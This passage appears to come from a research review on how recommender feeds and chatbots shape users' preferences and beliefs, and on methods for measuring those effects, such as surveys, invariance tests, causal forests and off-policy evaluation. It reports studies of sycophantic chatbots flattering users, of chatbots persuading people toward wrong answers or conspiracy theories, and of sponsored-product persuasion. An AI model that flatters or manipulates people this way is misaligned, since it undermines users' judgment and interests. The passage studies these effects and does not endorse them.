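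People in the sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference between products is a weaker explanation for this result, because the question was about participants' interactions with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed the measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

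The other three of the trial's four primary outcomes showed no clear effect. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about as well understood by other humans as the neutral group did, showed about as much intellectual humility, and rated themselves no more favourably against the average person. The published comparisons also show no drop, relative to the neutral group, in the time they spent with others over the three weeks.

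In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic style was the choice of 54.6% of them. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. They chose after three short exchanges with each style, so most of the demand for flattery seems to exist before long exposure could create it.

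Memory might also be expected to strengthen a chatbot's influence. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third had no information about them.

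People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate in all three groups. Personalisation also had no clear effect on how many implausible suggestions people accepted, how much they regretted sharing, or how comfortable they were asking a chatbot for advice. Akbulut and colleagues had aimed for a sample large enough to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones.

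Some of the observed effects were contrary to expectations. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. By the end, they were also less likely than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots in general is acceptable.

Whether people became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice depended on how the chatbot was personalised. Comfort fell over the week in the control and memory groups, but not in the group whose chatbot used the survey. The researchers suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so competes less with human advisers, but this is a guess. The study had no group without an AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the fall. Nor can it show that the chatbot caused the growth in closeness, since every participant had the same number of sessions.

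### Recommended videos and political opinions

Experiments on feeds have mostly measured political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube. The topics were gun control and the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, participants started with a video chosen at random and then picked each later video from four recommendations. A slanted system offered three videos from the same side as the previous video and one from the other side, while a balanced system offered two from each. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences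 of videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same.

The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. A change in viewing therefore does not necessarily mean a change in opinion. The surveys could detect some persuasion, because the randomly chosen first video affected moderates' views.

The slanted and balanced systems may have been too similar to produce a large effect. Even the balanced one always offered two videos from the side a person had just watched, so a determined partisan could watch only that side. Liu and colleagues also stress that they can't tell from 15 to 30 minutes of viewing what years of it would do, or rule out effects on small vulnerable groups. They cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led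 people to watch more balanced news but again had no detectable effect on attitudes.

### Switching a feed on and off

The largest experiments on real social networks took place during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the latest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

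That experiment only switched the algorithm off, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching one on. In 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed the index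 by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between supporters of the two parties. The estimates were very close to zero and quite precise. Neither switch affected wellbeing either. So the algorithm changed opinions on current issues but did not change more settled loyalties, at least over seven weeks.

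Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Posts from followed accounts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm followed accounts that would have made the conservative share of posts in a chronological feed 9 percentage points higher. If this explanation is right, opinions might persist because the exposure persists, much as the changed recommendations may have kept people up after the sleep reminders ended.

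The experiment did not randomise which feed people had used beforehand. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also have differed in personality or in how much they wanted to control what they saw. The two results come from different people, and nobody in the study was randomly assigned to have the algorithm switched on and then off again.

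To do that, a further experiment could switch a random group of users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, then switch half of them back. Researchers would also need to remove the newly followed accounts for a random part of that half. If opinions drifted back only among users whose new accounts were removed, continuing exposure to those accounts was maintaining the opinions. If opinions persisted whether or not the accounts were removed, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed had changed the users themselves.

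Other interventions can change hostility between parties. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds on X, which affected how they felt about the other side. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. The extension targeted hostile posts, whereas switching feeds changes the whole mix of posts. Finding no effect from switching therefore doesn't show that feeds have no influence on hostility.

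## Should preferences be measured by surveys or by behaviour?

To measure preferences, some experiments in the previous section asked people to rate a chatbot, others asked what they would choose next time, and one let them spend extra time saying goodbye. Economists call preferences inferred from what people say *stated preferences*, and those inferred from what people do *revealed preferences*.

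| Measure | Example on a video app | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | She watches six cooking clips in a row | What she did, given her options and mood |
| Ratings after use | She says whether a clip was worth her time | How she judges something she has just seen |
| Stated wishes for the future | She says whether she wants more clips like it | What she thinks she wants or will do |
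| Choices with something at stake | She can skip the adverts or unlock a cooking series, but not both | What she will give something up for |

Surveys and behaviour can give different results for the same person. A user may open an app out of habit, or keep watching after midnight when she had meant to go to bed. If her feed offers only quarrels and adverts, her clicks show only which she dislikes less. In a survey, she may say she wants documentaries because that sounds respectable, or give the answer she thinks the researcher hopes for. Attaching real consequences to answers discourages insincere ones, but it doesn't remove the effects of habit or weak self-control, as when people buy cigarettes they wish they didn't smoke.

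Even similar survey questions measure somewhat different things. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, compared three questions on a large video platform, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. People's stated intention to return for similar posts correlated at 0.63 with whether they said a video was worth their time, and at 0.58 with whether they said it matched their interests. The printed confidence intervals don't contain these correlations, so some of the figures must be wrong. The question about returning best predicted who came back the next day. That is useful to a company, but people also come back out of habit.

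### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether an engagement-based feed gives people what they say they want. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

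Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Yet participants valued the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the newest ones, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger.

Because the two sets were mixed together, participants could not easily favour one feed to please the researchers. Some may still have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry tweets, which would make the algorithm look worse than it is. Rating about twenty tweets in a row is also tiring, and careless answers would make real differences look smaller.

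Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The tweets came from a small pool, about half of which the algorithm had picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents in it.

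In a later study of news feeds, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged the feeds themselves. Their feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed more than random ones did, but contained a similar amount of news from across the political divide. So following stated preferences doesn't always narrow what people see.

Giving people what they say they want doesn't always please them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants were interviewed about what they wanted from a feed. They preferred the resulting feed to a standard one 40% of the time and the standard one 38% of the time. Many felt strongly one way or the other. Some participants may have described their wishes badly, or the system may have turned good descriptions into bad feeds.

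### When people want two things at once

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that engagement is a poor guide to what people want when their preferences are inconsistent. In their model, users can spend long sessions on a platform and get very little from them, and the platform can keep raising engagement until users suddenly quit.

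Suppose a woman opens an app to see a friend's video, which is worth 3 to her. Each further video is worth −0.5, because she would rather be asleep. After every video, she carries on without thinking with probability p. She watches p/(1 − p) further videos on average, so the average visit is worth 3 − 0.5 · p/(1 − p).

| Chance of carrying on | Clips per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.5 |
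| 0.80 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 10 | −1.5 |

If she can judge in advance what a visit will be worth, she will keep using the app in the first three cases and delete it in the fourth. As the app became harder to put down, the company would see her sessions grow from two clips to nearly seven, and then stop. An analyst who looked only at her clicks might think she had come to like the app more before she deleted it.

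Longer sessions can also mean that a user is better off. If each further clip were worth +0.5, a visit of five clips would be worth 5 to her instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues find that more engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes.

Other kinds of behaviour may help distinguish these cases. Milli and colleagues mention a method by Agarwal and colleagues based on when people return to a platform, on the theory that returning is a more considered choice than watching one more clip. But people can also return out of habit.

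### Surveys have their own errors

We can ask a user whether a visit was worthwhile, but the answer can depend on how we ask. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict it, but feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later.

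Survey results also depend on who answers. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys after skipped videos as well as watched ones, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who rarely respond. The weights depend on facts the company records, such as age and past activity, so they can't correct for people who respond only when something has annoyed them.

### Has the person changed, or only her use of the scale?

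In repeated surveys, people may also interpret the same question differently over time. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. Their average rating of its intelligence, on a seven-point scale, was 5.55 in the first week, then 4.75, 5.07 and 5.30 in the following weeks. They may have been disappointed in week two and then warmed to it, or their opinion may have stayed the same while their standard for a given rating became stricter and then relaxed. The group also shrank from 110 people to 84, and the less engaged were more likely to leave, which could raise the later averages without anyone changing their mind.

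*Measurement invariance* means that people with the same attitude give the same answers, on average, whenever researchers ask them. To test it, researchers need a scale with several questions. They assume that each answer works like this:

answer = starting point + weight × attitude + noise

Each question has its own starting point and weight. Researchers then check three increasingly strict conditions:

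- **Configural invariance:** the same questions group together in every survey.
- **Metric invariance:** each question also keeps the same weight. If it doesn't, its meaning may have changed.
- **Scalar invariance:** each question also keeps the same starting point. Researchers need this to compare averages over time.

Researchers fit a model that lets the weights and starting points vary between surveys, then force the weights to be equal, and then the starting points too. If the fit gets much worse when they add a constraint, they reject that constraint. A common rule allows a fit index called CFI to fall by up to 0.010 at each step. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) applied this rule to a scale of problematic AI use.

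Such limits are only conventions. *Talk2AI* (2026) tested 770 people's answers across four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI. In the test of scalar invariance, the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by 0.010 for a scale of trust in language models and by 0.011 for a scale of how much people enjoy thinking, and *Talk2AI* counts both as passes.

The same test can compare groups of people. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that Black and White Americans' answers generally met the metric condition but failed the scalar condition in three of four surveys. A Black American and a White American with the same attitude could therefore get different scores.

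Hwang and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha but no invariance test. Alpha measures how strongly the answers to a scale's questions correlate within one survey, so it would stay the same if everyone became one point stricter on every question. This omission is common. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026), a review of research that tracks people over time, identified 597 repeated measures that needed evidence of invariance. Researchers had tested or reported it for 35.8% of them, and only 16.4% reached the scalar level.

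Passing this test doesn't rule out a change in how strictly people rate, because if they become stricter on every question in proportion to its weight, this will appear in the model as a change in attitude. Researchers could check for this by having participants rate the same recorded conversation every week. If those ratings fell too, stricter standards would be a likely explanation, though people might also be getting bored with the recording.

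Comparison groups also help. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month field experiment with weekly surveys that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. If people in every group become stricter at the same rate, the change cancels out when researchers compare the groups. It won't cancel out if the feed changes people's standards, for example if a calmer feed makes an ordinary insult seem worse.

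### What wrong answers do to the estimates

Suppose a survey asks the users in the running example whether they are keen on the genre, and 10% of keen users and 10% of casual users give the wrong answer. If the true keen share is k, then

reported share = 0.9 · k + 0.1 · (1 − k) = 0.1 + 0.8 · k

With measurement error, the true long-run shares of 0.60 under heavy exposure and 0.33 under light exposure are measured as 0.58 and 0.37, so the true difference of 0.27 appears as 0.21. An analyst who knows the error rate can recover the true difference by dividing the measured one by 0.8.

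This correction fails if exposure affects the errors. Suppose a third of users in each group are keen, but 20% of the casual users under heavy exposure say they are keen because the genre is on their minds. The reported shares are then 0.43 under heavy exposure and 0.37 in the other group, a gap of about 0.07 when preferences don't differ.

Errors distort the results even more when the analyst tracks individuals. A person whose preference never changes will seem to switch between two surveys if exactly one of her answers is wrong. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

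Under heavy exposure, 12% of users switch each week once the keen share has settled, but the surveys would show 26% switching. An analyst who believed the answers would estimate a at 0.31 and b at 0.22, when the true values are 0.15 and 0.10. These estimates imply a long-run keen share of 0.58, which is nearly right, so checking the averages would not reveal the error.

A third weekly survey would separate errors in users' answers from changes in their preferences. The correlation between a user's answers is 0.47 one week apart and 0.35 two weeks apart. If the answers were accurate and the two-state model were right, the second correlation would be 0.47², or 0.22. Dividing the second correlation by the first, before rounding, gives 0.75, the true value of 1 − a − b. This is the earlier hidden Markov calculation, with survey answers in place of clicks.

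### A finding that a few errors overturned

*Classification Error in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Keane and Sauer, 2009) showed how much such errors can matter in real data. Ten years earlier, Hyslop had studied the employment of 1,812 married American women from 1979 to 1985. When his model allowed temporary influences on work to carry over from year to year, lasting differences between women seemed much less important than earlier research had suggested. He also found no clear evidence that these differences were related to how many children the women had or how much their husbands earned.

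Keane and Sauer used the same data and nearly the same model, but allowed some employment records to be wrong. They estimated that only 1.3 to 1.8% were. The table compares the models that also include an effect of past work:

| | Hyslop | Keane and Sauer, allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unmeasured variation due to lasting differences | 49% | 78% |
| Carry-over of temporary influences to the next year | −0.21 | 0.62 |
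| Effect of having worked the year before | 1.04 | 0.73 |

Lasting differences now explained most of the variation, and past work mattered less. Keane and Sauer also strongly rejected the hypothesis that these differences were unrelated to children or husbands' earnings.

One wrong record can make a woman who works every year seem to stop and start again, which adds two false changes. In the data, women's work status changed from one year to the next about 13% of the time. An error rate of 1.8% could account for up to 3.6 of those 13 percentage points.

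Keane and Sauer inferred the errors from patterns in the records, so their results depend on their model. But their error rates are plausible. In another survey, where interviewers went back a week later to check, 1.5% of people with jobs and 4% of people without them had given the wrong employment status.

Errors can also repeat, which makes people look more consistent than they are. In one version of the model, a woman who wasn't working had a 25% chance of being falsely recorded as employed if she had been recorded as employed the year before, and a 6% chance otherwise. Similarly, an app user might falsely deny liking celebrity gossip every time they are asked. Clicks contain errors too, such as accidental taps or a sister using the same account.

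### Two noisy readings of one state

An analyst can use both clicks and survey answers by treating them as noisy measurements of the same preference state, with a choice model for the clicks and error rates for the answers.

In the running example, if a user says she is keen, the odds that she really is go up by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each clip she skips halves the odds, because 40% of keen users and 80% of casual ones would skip it. Suppose the odds start out even. If she says she is keen and then skips three clips, the skips almost cancel out her survey answer, leaving odds of 9 to 8, or a 53% chance that she is keen.

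To use this method, the analyst needs to know how often answers are wrong. The app could ask some users the same question again the next day, when few tastes will have changed. If 18% give a different answer, the error rate is about 10%, provided that errors are independent and equally common in both directions. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would make the survey look more accurate than it is.

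Researchers could also add a third measure, such as a choice with something at stake. They can use three yes-or-no measures taken at the same time to estimate both the share of users who are keen and how often each measure is wrong, just as they can use three weeks of clicks to separate two types of people. This works only if the measures are unrelated among users in the same state. A bad mood that made people both skip clips and give negative answers would break this assumption.

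Companies already combine the two kinds of data, but they tend to treat survey answers as the truth. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's older rules classified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. A new model, which uses predictions of engagement to predict survey answers, raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%, so the two don't have to conflict. But if users exaggerate their interest in respectable topics in surveys, the model will reproduce the exaggeration.

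The assumption of a single hidden state may also be wrong. If liking and wanting diverge, as they may have with the warm chatbots, ratings could reflect one and clicks the other, and a one-state model would mix the two. The analyst could compare it with a model that has a separate state for each, to see which better predicts answers and clicks that were not used to fit either model. To compare two policies, the analyst should also estimate error rates separately in each randomised group, since a warm chatbot may change how people answer questions as well as what they want.

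## Can susceptibility be estimated for individuals?

The trials described so far mostly report average effects. An average can be close to zero because a system affects nobody, or because it moves some people one way and others the opposite way. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to estimate *susceptibility*, which is how much a given exposure changes a particular person's preferences.

### How an average can hide large effects

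Suppose an app randomly gives each user feed A or feed B, and half of each group end up keen on a genre. The average effect is zero, but two very different populations would produce this result:

| Out of 100 users | Feeds make no difference | Feeds have opposite effects |
|---|---|---|
| Keen with either feed | 50 | 20 |
| Keen only with feed A | 0 | 30 |
| Keen only with feed B | 0 | 30 |
| Keen with neither | 50 | 20 |

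In the second population, the feed affects what 60 users like. The trial can't show this because each user gets only one feed, so nobody observes what she would have liked with the other. Enrolling more users wouldn't solve this. In the running example, where 60% of users end up keen under heavy exposure and 33% under light, the share who are keen only because of heavy exposure could be anywhere from 27% to 60%.

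We can learn more from the trial if we record a trait that distinguishes people who respond differently. Suppose half the users are young, and 80% of them end up keen with feed A but only 20% with feed B, and the percentages are reversed for older users. Then the choice of feed must make a difference to at least 60% of users.

In the comics experiment, opposite effects on two groups of readers may have nearly cancelled out in the average. Average ratings of the office comic differed by only 0.05 points between the two reading orders, but alternating the series lowered daily readers' ratings by 0.65 points and raised less frequent readers' ratings by 0.55. Liu and colleagues don't say they planned to split readers this way.

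Everyone started with the same comic, so any effect of reading order should be absent at first and then grow. The gap between the two orders widened during the session among less frequent readers but stayed fairly constant among daily readers. The constant gap fits the earlier suggestion that one group happened to contain more generous raters. The evidence that enjoyment changed is therefore stronger for the less frequent readers.

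### Different starting points

People can also seem to differ in susceptibility when they differ only in their starting preferences. In the running example, heavy exposure raises every casual user's weekly chance of becoming keen from 0.05 to 0.15. In a group where everyone is casual, this adds 10 percentage points to the keen share after a week. In a group where 90% are already keen, it adds only 1 point, although casual users in both groups are equally susceptible.

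The same person can start out confident on one topic and unsure on another. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 reasoning questions, then had them discuss five with an adviser, usually a chatbot, that argued for an assigned answer. When participants weren't told the correct answers, the chatbot changed their minds 89% of the time in an experiment that ended with a question they were unsure about, and 44% of the time in one that ended with a question they had answered confidently and correctly. Someone may be easily persuaded about physics but not about probability, so a single "persuadability" score could be misleading.

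### Subgroups and causal forests

The simplest estimator is a *subgroup effect*, which is the difference between the randomised groups among, say, people under 40. If two subgroups each contain half the participants, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself.

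Researchers who test many characteristics will also find some differences by chance. If they test 20 characteristics at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect one false alarm on average, even if none of the characteristics matters. It therefore helps to *pre-register* an analysis, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. Analyses that weren't pre-registered are *exploratory*, and their results need to be tested again on new data.

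A *causal forest* is a machine-learning method that searches through many characteristics at once. A common version works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of participants and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, split people by whichever characteristic best separates large effects from small ones, then keep splitting the resulting groups.
3. In the second half, estimate the effect within each final group by comparing people who received different treatments.
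4. Repeat this with many random samples, and average the estimates for each person.

Choosing the splits on one half of the data and estimating effects on the other keeps chance patterns in the first half from inflating the estimates. Each estimate is still an average for people with similar recorded characteristics. Two women who give identical survey answers get the same estimate, even if the system would shift their preferences in opposite directions.

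### A separate slope for each person

If a study measures people repeatedly, researchers can use a *hierarchical model* to estimate a starting level and a rate of change (slope) for each person. They assume that these values follow a distribution across people, usually a bell curve.

Akbulut and colleagues fitted such a model to their five days of chatbot conversations. Closeness to the chatbot rose by an average of 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale. Individual people's slopes had a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of 0.35. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about a third of people came to feel less close to the chatbot over the five days.

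Five ratings give a noisy slope for any one person, so the model pulls each estimate towards the average. This is called *shrinkage*:

estimate = average slope + w · (her own slope − average slope)

w = variance of true slopes / (variance of true slopes + noise variance)

Suppose a woman's closeness ratings are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The best straight line through them rises by 0.80 per session. The study's published effect sizes imply that single ratings have a noise variance of about 0.59, which gives a slope fitted to five sessions a noise variance of 0.059. The weight w is then 0.12/0.179 = 0.67, and her estimated slope is 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.65 = 0.59. After only three sessions, her own slope would have been 0.50 and w only 0.29, for an estimate of 0.25. (The full model also uses the relationship between starting levels and slopes, which this calculation leaves out.)

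Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it also makes unusual people look more ordinary. The estimates also remain very uncertain, with a 95% range for this woman's slope of about 0.2 to 1.0. Someone whose ratings never changed would get an estimate of 0.05, with a range from −0.34 to 0.44, so we couldn't say whether that person was growing closer to the chatbot or more distant.

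Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less. They classified each person by whether that person's estimated slopes for wanting and liking were positive or negative. Wanting rose on average, so shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, would tend to put people with uninformative ratings in the group whose wanting rose.

These slopes also measure change over time, not the effect of the chatbot's warmth. A person who grew attached to a warm version might have grown just as attached to a cold one.

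### Randomising the same person repeatedly

To estimate the effect on one person, researchers have to expose her to both conditions. In a *single-person trial*, she switches between them in random order. In a *micro-randomised trial*, researchers do this with many people, randomly choosing each person's condition at many moments, such as every time they open an app.

Suppose an app randomly gives a viewer heavy or light exposure to a genre each week, and she rates the genre at the end of the week. The difference between her average ratings after heavy and light weeks estimates her average response. If other influences make her ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, ten weeks of each condition give a standard error of 0.45 points. It would take about 64 weeks in total for an effect of half a point to be twice the standard error. A hierarchical model can reduce the number of weeks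 needed per person by combining many people's records and fitting a separate slope for each person's response to exposure.

The method assumes that her response stays much the same throughout the trial. It also has to account for *carry-over*, the effect of earlier exposures on later measurements. If the app in the running example chose heavy or light exposure at random every week, the keen share would settle at 0.50. It would then be only 0.05 higher after a heavy week than after a light one, because most people who became keen in earlier weeks would still be keen. The long-run difference between constant heavy and constant light exposure is 0.27, more than five times as large.

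An analyst who trusts the two-state model can correct for this. Only casual users can become keen, and they make up half the users, so a difference of 0.05 means heavy exposure raises their weekly chance of becoming keen by 0.10. An analyst who doesn't trust the model needs longer blocks of each condition, or breaks that let the earlier effect wear off. If exposure has changed someone permanently, no break will be long enough. Single-person trials are therefore better suited to temporary responses, such as boredom with a comic, than to lasting changes in taste.

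In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people's earlier conversations with a chatbot affected how much it persuaded them later. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, a good record gave the chatbot no advantage. A researcher who treated the five conversations as separate tests of one person's susceptibility would get different results depending on what happened in the earlier conversations.

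### Who do chatbots persuade?

Recent studies have looked for characteristics that predict susceptibility, although they mostly measure beliefs and attitudes instead of preferences. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against that theory. An exploratory causal forest estimated the gap in belief change between people who heard arguments for the theory and people who heard arguments against it. The estimated gap was 17.5 points on a 100-point scale for the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter.

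People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by 5.4 points per standard deviation of trust, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Politics, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict susceptibility. The topic mattered about as much as the person. The effect was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51. Because participants chose their own theories, this difference could reflect either the theories or the kinds of people who choose them.

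In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pre-registered the same analysis for two experiments, which makes the paper a better check on replication. Participants wrote a story with an AI about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. The problem was cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Control groups read an expert's story or wrote with the AI about something unrelated.

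The researchers had predicted larger effects on people who knew less about the topic. In the science experiment, writing the personal story made the issue feel closer by 1.09 standard deviations among less familiar participants and 0.52 among the rest, compared with unrelated writing. Familiarity was the only predictor in either experiment that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But people who know a topic well may already feel close to it and have less room to feel closer, in which case the gap would reflect different starting points rather than different susceptibility.

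The average effect on support for science funding, compared with unrelated writing, was 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was 0.21 among less familiar participants and close to zero among the others, so the average obscured a difference between the groups, though their effects were not opposite.

Other predictors have a weaker record:

| Possible sign of susceptibility | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
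|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Costello and colleagues, exploratory | Attitudes to AI were not a reliable predictor for Ashkinaze and colleagues |
| Little enjoyment of effortful thinking | Jones and colleagues, three experiments pooled | The full susceptibility scale gave inconsistent results within single experiments |
| Less education or expertise | Small effect of education in Costello and colleagues | Expertise gave no protection in Jones and colleagues |
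| Younger age | Same estimate in both of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, but neither survived correction | No reliable association in Costello and colleagues |
| Personal distress | Larger effect in one of Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparisons | Smaller effect in another |

Even a predictor that replicates may predict one person's behavior poorly. In Jones and colleagues' pooled data, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a susceptibility-to-persuasion questionnaire were 3.9 percentage points more likely to give way. If the average person gives way 75% of the time, someone with a high score might do so 79% of the time and someone with a low score 71%. A company that used this score to decide whom to protect would make many mistakes.

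### Protection and targeting

Better estimates could help a company protect susceptible users, for example by showing them less of a harmful kind of content. Advertisers and political campaigns could use the same estimates to choose whom to target. A rough score is more useful for targeting than for protection, because an advertiser can profit from being right slightly more often than chance, while any susceptible users a protective system misses are still exposed to harm.

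A seller could gain a lot from this kind of influence without knowing who is susceptible. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% depending on the experimental condition, when picking at random would have given 20%. Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailoring added little to political persuasion and another in which it made messages clearly more effective.

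Some protections don't require individual estimates either. Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its effect when promoting conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely reduced its effect when arguing against them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning shown to a random group of participants before a chatbot tried to change their views.

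Targeting would be hard to detect from average effects. If a company shifted the preferences of 5% of its users by half a standard deviation and left the rest alone, the average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, too small for most trials to detect. An auditor with access to the company's logs could instead check whether people the company's models rate as easy to influence see more persuasive content than others with similar interests.

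## Can old logs show the long-term effects of a new system?

A company would need a year-long experiment to measure what a new recommender does to people over a year, but it already has years of logs from the old one. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy, such as the old recommender, to estimate how another would perform.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes two basic approaches. The analyst can fit a model of users and run the new policy on it, or reweight the old logs to resemble those the new policy would have produced.

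### Weighting whole sequences

A user's log alternates between what the system showed and how she responded. To get the probability of the whole log, multiply the policy's chance of each action by the user's chance of each response. The user's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's chance of the action ÷ old policy's chance of it)

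The analyst multiplies each user's outcome by that user's weight and averages the results over all users. This method extends the single-exposure weighting described earlier and doesn't require knowing how preferences change.

The problem is that the weights can become very large. Suppose the video app tossed a coin for each user every week to choose heavy or light exposure to a genre, and the new system would always choose heavy. After 20 weeks, the only logs the new system could have produced come from users who got heavy exposure every week. On average, that is one user in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Each of these users gets a weight of 1,048,576, and everyone else gets zero.

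With 10 million users, the estimate would be based on about ten people. Even if the app could measure perfectly who had become keen, the estimated keen share would have a standard error of about 0.25. That is almost as large as the difference between the long-run shares under heavy exposure (0.60) and light exposure (0.33), so the two would be hard to distinguish.

Similar policies are much easier to compare. If the new system chose heavy exposure 60% of the time, the 10 million logs would be about as informative as 4.6 million logs from the new system over 20 weeks, but only as informative as fewer than 4,000 over 200 weeks.

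The positivity condition, also called *overlap*, now applies at every step, so the old policy must have had some chance of doing whatever the new one would do at each step. A deterministic old policy usually fails this condition. If the app always showed the clip with the highest score, no log contains a user who saw the clip with the second-highest score in the same situation, and collecting more logs from that policy won't change this.

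The analyst also has to know how likely the old policy was to choose each action. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compared several off-policy estimates for a large recommender. One kind of weighting produced discrepancies, which the paper attributes to an imperfect estimate of the old policy and to clipping. Clipping caps the largest weights, which makes an estimate more stable but biases it.

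### Smaller weights

Clicks in week 3 can't depend on what the app shows in week 4, so the analyst can weight them using only the first three ratios. One user in eight has a matching log for those three weeks. These *per-step weights* help a lot in estimating total clicks over 20 weeks, but an estimate of preferences in week 20 still requires all 20 ratios.

The *doubly robust* estimators mentioned earlier use weights to correct a model's predictions:

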